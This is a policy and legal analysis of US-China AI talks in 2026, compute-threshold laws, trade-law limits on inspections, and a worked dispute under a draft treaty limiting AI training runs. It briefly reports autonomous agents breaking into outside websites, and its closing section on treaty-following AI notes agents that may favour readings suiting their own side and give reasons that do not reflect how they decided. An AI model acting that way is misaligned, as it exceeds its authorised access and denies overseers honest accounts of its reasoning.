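President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has AI as item 7.

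| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference over the date does not matter, because no duty depended on the exact day. Strictly, "by November" could mean before November starts, but China's commerce ministry wrote "before the end of November", according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry also reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already held a first session.

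The difference between "SI" and "AI" could matter more. The two texts probably cover the same events, because Trump uses "SI" for the whole technology; he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost every mental task, and under that definition the channel would cover hardly any of today's incidents. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Beijing has confirmed only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the Chinese text keeps "AI".

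If a later treaty used both "SI" and "artificial intelligence", the parties could avoid a dispute by stating that the two terms mean the same thing and defining them once.

Neither text defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash, and who will answer an alert on each side. Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents with its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

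Staffing was a problem at an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the United States, which sent mainly technical experts, and China, whose delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two governments could start by testing the word "incident" on a recent case. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The governments could decide whether the same break-in at a Chinese site would have required a call to Beijing, and within how many hours. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, warns that it is unclear how one government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

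### What the two governments reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and that the White House had not yet published its own account.

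The American version so far comes mainly from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an agreement that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since a ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but perhaps not the second. The article also mentions "other safeguards" without naming them. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

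Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's but much less specific. For example, a commander who sets a weapon's rules in advance could claim to keep it under human control without approving each strike. Treating the military rule, or any other reported minimum safeguard, as an agreed commitment would be premature until both governments publish the same wording. Their next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

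### Source code and inspectors

An agreement on frontier AI could require its member states to keep training below a limit, report large training runs and serious incidents, admit inspectors, and keep advanced chips away from states outside it. The published draft treaties combine these four duties in different ways. Each duty would interact with different existing rules.

Inspectors may want to read a developer's code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars a party from demanding the source code of another party's company, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Its second paragraph lets a regulator obtain the code for a specific "investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. An inspection of one company's model fits this exception.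 A rule that every foreign developer must deposit its code with an agency before selling anything would be hard to fit within it, because no specific inquiry would have begun.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which neither the United States nor China has joined, contains a similar ban in Article 14.17 without the exception for regulators. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A chatbot with millions of subscribers is probably mass-market software, but an unreleased model is not. A government could also use the general exceptions in Article 29.1, which allow measures necessary to protect human life, though it would have to show why inspectors could not do their work with less access.

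Neither clause clearly covers model weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how a model responds, because weights are not written as source code. A data centre's electricity bills and records of chip use are not source code either, so inspectors who only need to check the amount of training compute could do most of their work without requesting any. If they do need code, the new agreement should include a clause that names Articles 19.16 and 14.17 and takes priority over them, though it would bind only those trade partners that join.

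Trade secret rules are easier to reconcile with inspections. Article 39 of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect secret business information from people who acquire or use it dishonestly. An inspector can read such information under legal authority without acting dishonestly, but would be acting dishonestly by passing it to a rival. USMCA Article 20.77 requires penalties for officials who disclose trade secrets without authority. Both rules are compatible with inspections as long as the agreement binds inspectors to secrecy, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

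### Rules on chips

A treaty might require AI chips to report their location so that inspectors can find large clusters. A national law that made this compulsory would be a "technical regulation" under the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.2 allows such a regulation if it restricts trade no more than necessary for a legitimate objective, and names national security and human safety as examples. A government would have to justify the rule, but it could comply with both treaties.

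Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard. In *US–Tuna II*, a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat the definition in a regional dolphin agreement as an international standard because new states could join that agreement only by invitation. The body that sets standards under a frontier AI agreement should therefore be open to every WTO member, so that regulations following those standards can benefit from the presumption.

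Export limits are harder to reconcile with WTO law. Article XI of the GATT bans most export restrictions, including restrictive licensing, but not export taxes. The United States already relies on licences. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 it announced a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. All five countries belong to the WTO and could complain under Article XI, and the United States would presumably cite its security.

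A duty to withhold chips from outsiders would create a treaty conflict under the strict definition. The AI agreement would oblige Northland to its partners to ban chip sales to Eastland, a WTO member that stayed out, but Northland's obligations to Eastland under Article XI of the GATT would prohibit the ban. A GATT exception might cover it, but Northland would find out only after a dispute.

A better solution is a WTO waiver like the one for the Kimberley Process, an arrangement to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds. Its participants promise not to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it. In 2003 WTO members waived Article XI and the rules against discrimination so that participants could keep this promise, and they have since renewed the waiver. WTO rules let three-quarters of the members grant a waiver, but members normally decide by consensus, so a large country that refused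 to join the AI agreement could probably block one. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with outsiders, and no WTO panel has ruled against it, but that record is reassuring mainly because almost every country joined.

### Investors who lose money

If a new training limit left a foreign investor's data centre half idle, many investment treaties would let the investor seek compensation from arbitrators. Article 9.8 of the CPTPP, for example, requires compensation when a government expropriates an investment, even indirectly. Annex 9-B adds that non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare do not count as indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". Older treaties often lack this protection for regulators.

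Such claims can end in different ways. In 2016 arbitrators rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay over large health warnings and limits on brand variants. They noted that Uruguay was carrying out its duties under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion to end their disputes over its early closure of nuclear plants. One of them, the Swedish company Vattenfall, had taken Germany to arbitration.

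Investment treaties usually expose a state to compensation claims over a regulation rather than forbidding it, so a state can keep the training limit and pay investors. A frontier agreement could reduce the amount owed by announcing the limit well before it applies and recording that the parties consider it a public-welfare measure. The United States and China have no bilateral investment treaty with each other, but each has many with other countries.

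### How national laws count compute

The EU AI Act has the lowest of the main compute thresholds for advanced models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the compute used. Unless this argument succeeds, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists chemical and biological attacks, cyber offences and loss of human control among the risks that concern regulators.

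The act counts compute cumulatively. According to its recital 111, the total covers work that improves the model before release, including pre-training, making synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer two ways to estimate it. The first uses the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the running time in seconds, $H$ each chip's maximum operations per second, and $U$ the average share of that maximum in use. The second method works from the model's design. For a common type of language model with $P$ parameters (learned numbers) and $D$ units of training text, it gives

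$$C \approx 6PD$$

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion units of text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold but well below the American ones, which are ten times the European figure.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
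| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information and normally report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations, with terms close to California's | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |
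| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | A public service in China that can influence opinion, whatever its compute | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm |

None of these laws requires anyone to train a large model, so a company could obey all of them and a treaty limit on training runs as well. But they let a developer train a model of any size once it completes the required paperwork. If the treaty obliges each party to prohibit runs above the limit, a party with only these laws would be in breach as soon as the treaty took effect, so it would need implementing legislation.

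The reporting deadlines also differ without conflicting. If a treaty required a report within 48 hours, a developer that met that deadline would also satisfy New York and California. Differences in how governments count computing power are a more serious problem. The European total expressly includes computing power used to make synthetic data, while California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications. Two governments could therefore agree on the same number in a treaty and each apply its own national method. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that in July 2026 the analyst Paul Triolo expected the American and Chinese governments to try to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model". They would also have to agree on which uses of computing power to count.

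A numerical threshold in national law can disappear quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Washington against the states

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025). It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatens some states with the loss of broadband funding, and calls for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would override many state rules. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California can enforce SB 53 unless a court ruling or an act of Congress stops it.

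California's law would not excuse an American breach, and Congress could override a conflicting state AI law by passing a law to carry out the treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that carried out a treaty with Britain on migratory birds, although Missouri claimed the right to regulate those birds itself. State laws about how people use AI are less likely to conflict with a treaty. Illinois, for instance, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that discriminates against workers, a rule that has little to do with training limits.

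If a treaty required incident reports and the United States relied on California's law to collect them, a successful federal lawsuit against that law would leave the country without the legislation it needed to comply. Federal negotiators should therefore list the state provisions they rely on, and Congress should enact federal replacements before or when it overrides those provisions.

### Chinese rules on data

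China's 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not affect a limit on training or most inspections of laboratories. The Data Security Law of 2021 could cause more trouble, because Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without Chinese authorities' approval.

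A company could argue that an international inspectorate is neither a foreign court nor a police force. Even if the article does cover the inspectorate, it requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties, so they could approve the inspectors' access and comply with both the article and the agreement. The two would conflict if an official refused. China should give a standing approval when it joins, so that inspectors do not have to apply for each log file. American officials would face a comparable difficulty if an owner demanded a warrant.

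### Whether governments want binding rules

The American government has said it does not want worldwide rules. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, advocated "the rejection of global governance", according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). After the September summit, Trump gave a reason based on competition, saying in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the United States leads China by at least a year and will not be "putting on brakes". An equal limit on both countries would disadvantage the leader more, because it would give the other time to catch up.

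Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. Events since September support both views. The United States agreed to an incident channel, then tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

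Others want broader rules. In Geneva in July, the UN secretary-general called for a global governance system, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to play a central role and describes its talks with Washington as a pathway to global governance. But China risks little by supporting a global system that the United States rejects. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a leading Chinese university, notes that Beijing has not publicly set clear objectives for the bilateral talks and has left much of the agenda to the Americans.

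The two governments may therefore disagree about where to negotiate before they discuss any limits. A frontier agreement negotiated at the United Nations would conflict with the American position, while a bilateral one would leave out the European Union, which has already legislated on the subject. According to the Brookings analysis that finds room for understandings, the two countries first have to settle how the talks relate to chip controls and freely available models, and when to bring in others.

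Washington and Beijing have more common ground on specific dangers. Bessent has said the talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Incident reporting would be the easiest duty to put into a treaty. California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel. Negotiators would mainly have to decide which reports go abroad, how quickly, and what each government may do with them.

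## Worked example: one limit on AI training read in two ways

A limit on training would be much harder to negotiate than incident reports, and governments that accepted the same number could still disagree about which operations count towards it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest public draft of a treaty with such a limit. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published it in November 2025. They think artificial superintelligence (ASI) could kill everyone, and they want to halt work towards it until somebody knows how to build it safely. They accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and describe its numbers as best guesses.

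### The draft's limits and institutions

| Limit | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger run on a model after its pre-training |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit |

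These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only the draft adds a strict limit on post-training.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement and acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body runs the monitoring and proposes changes to technical definitions, but each council member can veto its decisions. The technical body's director-general may change the numerical limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the treaty (Article XIV), so all the other parties could be bound by wording they never accepted.

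Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the host state must report the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing.

### An invented case

Suppose a treaty contains the sentence "No party shall permit anyone to train an AI model using more than 10^24 FLOP" but does not define "train". The aim in its preamble is to prevent "further increases in the capabilities of general-purpose models", and another article requires reports on "the training and later adjustment" of models. Its institutions and deadlines are those of the draft.

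A developer in State A uses an older model to write practice problems with solutions, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, in which the new model learns to predict text, and 3 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely. State A counts only the pre-training and considers the model lawful, but State B counts all three stages and alleges a breach.

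| Operations counted | Total FLOP | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only (State A) | 8 × 10^23 | 20% under |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10% over |
| Pre-training and data generation | 1.2 × 10^24 | 20% over |
| All three (State B) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 50% over |

State A can argue that specialists often mean pre-training when they discuss limits on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for instance, uses a threshold for pre-training as its example of a limit. The article on reports also mentions "later adjustment" separately from training. State A can also argue from the treaty's purpose that a developer needs to be able to calculate its total before it starts, and that State B's method has no obvious stopping point. If the older model's output counts, State B could next add the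 operations that trained the older model.

State B can answer that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters just as pre-training does, so it is training in the ordinary sense of the word. On State A's reading, a developer could stop pre-training just below the limit and then do as much reinforcement learning as it liked, which would defeat the aim in the preamble. The draft's own figures also support State B a little. They give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, so the R1 figure apparently includes the later training.

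It is less clear whether the generated data should count. Writing practice problems doesn't change any model's parameters, which favours State A. But a model also generates a lot of text when it attempts problems during reinforcement learning, and State B could reasonably ask why that text should count if text written a week earlier does not.

State B has the better reading on reinforcement learning, and State A probably has the better one on data. Under those readings, the total breaches the limit by only 10%. Developers often estimate such totals from their hardware, as the European Commission allows, and the result depends on how busy the chips were. If the developer's chips were 10% less busy than estimated, the total would be 0.99 × 10^24, just under the limit. State B therefore also needs the developer's records to show a breach.

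### What the draft's definitions would decide

Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and it names reinforcement learning. Generating data with another model does not fit that definition, so State B's 4 × 10^23 drops out. (The draft does list data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. An inspector could therefore refuse a run because its way of generating data is not on the technical body's list of approved techniques.)

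The reinforcement learning is a post-training run because it follows pre-training. It used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the separate post-training limit of 10^23, so the developer has broken the rule whether or not anyone adds the two runs together.

According to the draft's commentary, however, the post-training limit is "meant to apply" to models that existed before the agreement. If so, a new model's reinforcement learning would only have to stay below 10^24. Both runs do, and the draft has no rule for adding them up, so State A's reading would prevail.

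The text should prevail over the commentary because it defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, then says that training an older model counts "in addition". The definition of the limit introduces older models with "e.g.", so they are only an example. A tribunal would probably treat the commentary as drafting history, which cannot displace a clear text. Still, both passages appear in the same document, and negotiators would have to decide which one reflects the intended limit.

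Because there is no rule for adding runs together, the developer could also get around the limit by dividing its reinforcement learning into four runs of 7.5 × 10^22, each below 10^23. Each run would need the inspectors' approval, and they could refuse, but they would have no written rule to cite.

The draft does keep developers from undercounting operations that use less precise numbers. Chips can perform these operations faster, and a developer might claim that each one counts as only half a standard operation. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

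### A statute that hides the logs

The developer's training logs would show which work ran on which chips, and for how long. Article IV of the draft lets the technical body request any documentation about a monitored run. But State A's Industrial Secrets Act forbids anyone to show such logs to foreign officials without the owner's consent, and the developer refuses to give it. State A cannot obey both rules, so this is a treaty conflict in the strict sense. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, State A cannot use the act to excuse a breach of the treaty.

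State A might have tried to protect the act with a reservation when it joined. The draft does not mention reservations, so the ordinary test of compatibility with the treaty's purpose would apply. The reservation would probably fail that test because, according to the preamble, the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties".

The draft already protects much of what the act is meant to protect. Inspectors review code and data at the site or through a secure system, the inspected state supervises and logs their access to data, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. State A's parliament could reasonably accept those safeguards in place of the owner's consent, though it would have to meet and vote. Under Article VII, chips must be switched off if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. This rule is sensible because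 a state that withholds the evidence loses the use of its chips, but it works only if neither council member overturns the technical body's assessment.

### The procedure in hours and days

The deadlines below come from Articles X and XI of the draft. The two dates marked with an asterisk are assumptions, because the draft sets no deadline for those steps.

| Time | Step | Dispute over counting | Dispute over logs |
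|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | State B notifies State A, the director-general and the council | Alleges 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Asks for the logs |
| Hour 36 | State A must acknowledge the notice | Does so | Does so |
| Day 5 | State A must provide clarification | Answers that only 8 × 10^23 counts | Cites its Industrial Secrets Act |
| Day 6* | State B turns to the council | The technical body holds closed sessions | State B requests a challenge inspection |
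| Day 9* | The council approves the inspection by consensus | Waits for evidence | The 24 hours for access begin |
| Day 10 | State A must give access to the site | Inspectors count the chips | The developer still withholds the logs |
| No deadline | The council decides whether there was a violation | Needs consensus | Needs consensus |

Inspectors could be inside the building in under two weeks. By comparison, the Radio Regulations Board took seven months to make its first request to disable Starlink terminals in Iran, and the United States and Mexico needed almost five years to resolve their dispute over telephone charges. The draft borrows its clarification deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortens it from ten days to five. This speed is meant to encourage states to wait for a ruling before they act on their own.

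Even so, the procedure is slow compared with the training. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP under favourable conditions. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours, so a developer could start and finish the largest lawful run before State A had to acknowledge a complaint about it. The draft relies on approval before the run to prevent this.

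That approval also changes which reading prevails. The stricter reading prevails before a run, because either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse to sign, but the looser one prevails afterwards, because the council can find a violation only by consensus. If State A is one of the two council members, it can block a finding against itself, since the draft does not exclude the accused from the vote. A council member could also block a finding against an ally.

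State A has other ways to delay. Both the inspecting and the inspected side must approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection, so State A could reject one name after another. It could also announce that the data centre does military work. The draft has no general security exception, but Article VII allows less physical access at sensitive sites and does not require a state to claim that status before a complaint arrives. Some governments made similarly late claims under the ITU's military exemption.

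State B may also be unable to get the evidence. If a company in a country outside the treaty generated the practice problems, monitoring never covered its chips. If the developer has deleted its logs, State B may never learn whether the real total was 1.1 × 10^24 or 0.99 × 10^24.

### How a 10% excess could lead to force

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state should normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The council reviews each action, though not necessarily beforehand, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

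This article is riskier than it looks because, under Article II, unauthorised development in violation of the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That presumption covers even a model 10% over the limit, though nobody would say such a model meets the treaty's definition of ASI, an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. If State B is right about reinforcement learning and nobody authorised the development, State A's developer is presumed to be building ASI. State B would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but it would make that judgment itself.

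The paper argues that the threat of force deters cheating and that stating the conditions openly reduces misuse. It is right that states would consider force anyway if they believed their survival was at stake. But the presumption is a bad idea for disputes about counting, and should apply only to hidden runs or to runs that continue after a ruling.

Article XII also conflicts at least partly with the UN Charter. Article XII relies on the Charter's right of self-defence in Article 51, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack has begun. Under Article 103, the Charter prevails over any other treaty. A state that never joined the agreement has not promised to tolerate a strike.

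### Five clauses that would help

The following clauses are invented. The most useful is a counting rule with examples:

> The FLOP used to train a model are all operations in every process that changes its parameters, plus all operations that generate data mainly for training it, whoever performs them. Example 1: If pre-training uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP, reinforcement learning 3 × 10^23 and data generation 4 × 10^23, the total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Example 2: The operations a chatbot used to write text for its ordinary users do not count.

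This adopts State B's total, because a rule that left out generated data would encourage developers to use more of it. The cost is that developers must trace data they buy from others, and some sellers will not know how many operations it took. "Mainly" will also cause arguments. A more basic objection is that even a perfect count measures the wrong thing, since what matters is how capable the model is. The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant after $n$ years, the limit would have to be

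$$T_n = \frac{10^{24}}{3^n}$$

which is about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. The draft tries to slow this trend by restricting research on better training methods, but its authors expect some progress anyway.

The rule therefore needs regular updates:

> The technical body may add examples by a two-thirds vote of its expert board. They apply to runs that begin at least 30 days later, unless the council rejects them by consensus.

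Under the draft, one council member can veto such a change, whereas here both would have to oppose it to block it. Governments may object that experts could tighten the treaty one example at a time, and the United States made a similar complaint about the Radio Regulations Board's reading of the Starlink rules. Leaving the limit itself to the council would partly answer that objection, but a new example can have the same effect as a lower limit, so some governments will want a right of appeal.

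Because a run can be over in a day, the accused state should have to stop first and argue afterwards:

> A state that receives a notice of concern about a model shall, within six hours, halt its training and prevent its copying or release. If the council has not ruled within 21 days, five independent experts shall rule by majority within ten more days. The halt lasts until the council or the experts rule.

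The draft requires a halt when a party itself discovers a run above the limit, but State A denies that there is one. The technical body can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but that does not address this dispute. If complaints triggered an automatic halt, State B could use them to delay a competitor. To discourage this, a state whose complaints fail twice in a year could lose the right to an automatic halt for the next year. That penalty would not fully compensate a developer whose chips had stood idle for a month, and large powers may refuse to let a panel of five experts overrule them. Without a panel of this kind, though, the accused state can wait out any deadline.

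A priority clause would deal with the logs:

> No party may rely on its own secrecy laws, or on a duty under another treaty, to withhold training logs from authorised inspectors. Between the parties, this article prevails over every treaty except the Charter of the United Nations.

The part about national law mostly repeats Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, but it names the evidence, so State A could not claim that the treaty didn't cover logs. This part would not override a trade agreement with a country that had not joined the treaty. Developers will object that the inspectors come from rival states and will remember what they read even if they copy nothing. This risk is real, and is a reason to let inspectors see running times and chip use before they ask for anything about the method.

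Finally, the law should be ready before the treaty takes effect:

> This agreement enters into force 30 days after the United States and China have each shown the technical body that their law allows inspectors to read training logs within 24 hours of a request. Every other state shall show the same before it joins.

The draft has no article on entry into force, so under the Vienna Convention it would have to wait for every negotiating state to consent. It also calls for legislation on penalties for restricted research but sets no date, and the main objection to this clause is delay. A legislature can add a great deal to such a law before passing it, as the American limits on chemical inspections show, and chips become harder to track the longer an agreement takes, according to the draft. The two governments could reduce the harm from delay by applying the training limit provisionally from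 the day they sign.

### What verification can establish

Better evidence would help State B with the 10% margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on using chips to check compliance, finds that the compute rules in the European Union and in President Biden's revoked order relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and inspectors re-run a sample of it on a computer that both sides trust. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the efficiency the draft assumes, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of the disputed reinforcement learning, takes about 84,000 chip-hours, or 1.2%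 of the total. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the month's chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart caution that most of the methods they cover need years of development, although inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology.

None of this would decide what "train" means. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world as raw evidence of what the chips did, but expressly does not address which work should be allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, but takes no position on which research to prohibit. Leaving these questions open is reasonable, since engineers have no authority to settle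 what governments promised.

But a measuring method can favour one reading even if no one intended it to. One of the more promising ideas in Scher and Thiergart's report is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but slow connections to the outside. The group can then run a finished model and send out text, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run. An older model could still write practice problems on these chips, because that only requires producing text. Inspectors who relied on this equipment would leave out the 4 × 10^23 FLOP that State B counts. Governments should therefore agree on the counting rule before they buy the equipment.

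### When to raise the limit, and how fast a state may leave

Finke asks when the parties should relax a compute limit and grades possible conditions by whether they track the risk, whether everyone can tell when they are met, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed end date is easy to check but is only weakly tied to safety. A year without serious AI incidents is also easy to check, but a state could stage an incident to keep the limit in place. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

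Finke would postpone the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This avoids fixing a test that nobody yet knows how to write. But a state that wants the limit to end would have a reason to reject every proposal, so the limit should continue unless the parties vote to end it.

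Finke ranks accuracy first, national freedom second and ease of verification third. The invented case is a reason to rank verification higher, because the two governments in it disagree even about a number, and they could disagree much more easily about whether society was "prepared".

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began could resume training in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could plausibly catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

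The draft is more concerned about the state that leaves. During the draft's 12-month notice period, that state must hand over its covered chips and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A state that leaves because it feels threatened is unlikely to do that. Yet Finke's four-month period could be too short for the counting dispute, because State A might be gone before the council ruled if the council had no deadline. The 31-day limit on rulings proposed above would make Finke's period workable.

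### AI systems that follow the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build treaty obligations into the AI agents they deploy. An agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that breached a designated treaty. If this worked, inspectors would have less to check, and a government could not secretly use an agent to breach a treaty and then blame the agent. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make today's systems refuse such actions, but that achieving this with much more capable systems may be extremely hard.

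Suppose State A's agent has to schedule the reinforcement learning. If State A has taught it that only pre-training counts, it adds up 8 × 10^23 FLOP and goes ahead. State B's agent, given the same treaty text, would refuse. Both would be following the treaty as their governments understand it. The article recognises this risk, and adds that an agent may favour readings that suit its own side and give reasons that do not reflect how it reached its answer. It considers guiding the agents with either the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or a special set of rules and a body to settle disputes. The second is better here, because human judges who apply the Vienna rules to the same case still disagree.

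The article also suggests that governments might not need to see an agent's true reasoning if they can test the agent until they all accept its answers. The examples in the counting rule would make a good first test. An agent that met a case the examples don't cover should stop and ask the technical body, whose answer would become a new example for every party's agents.

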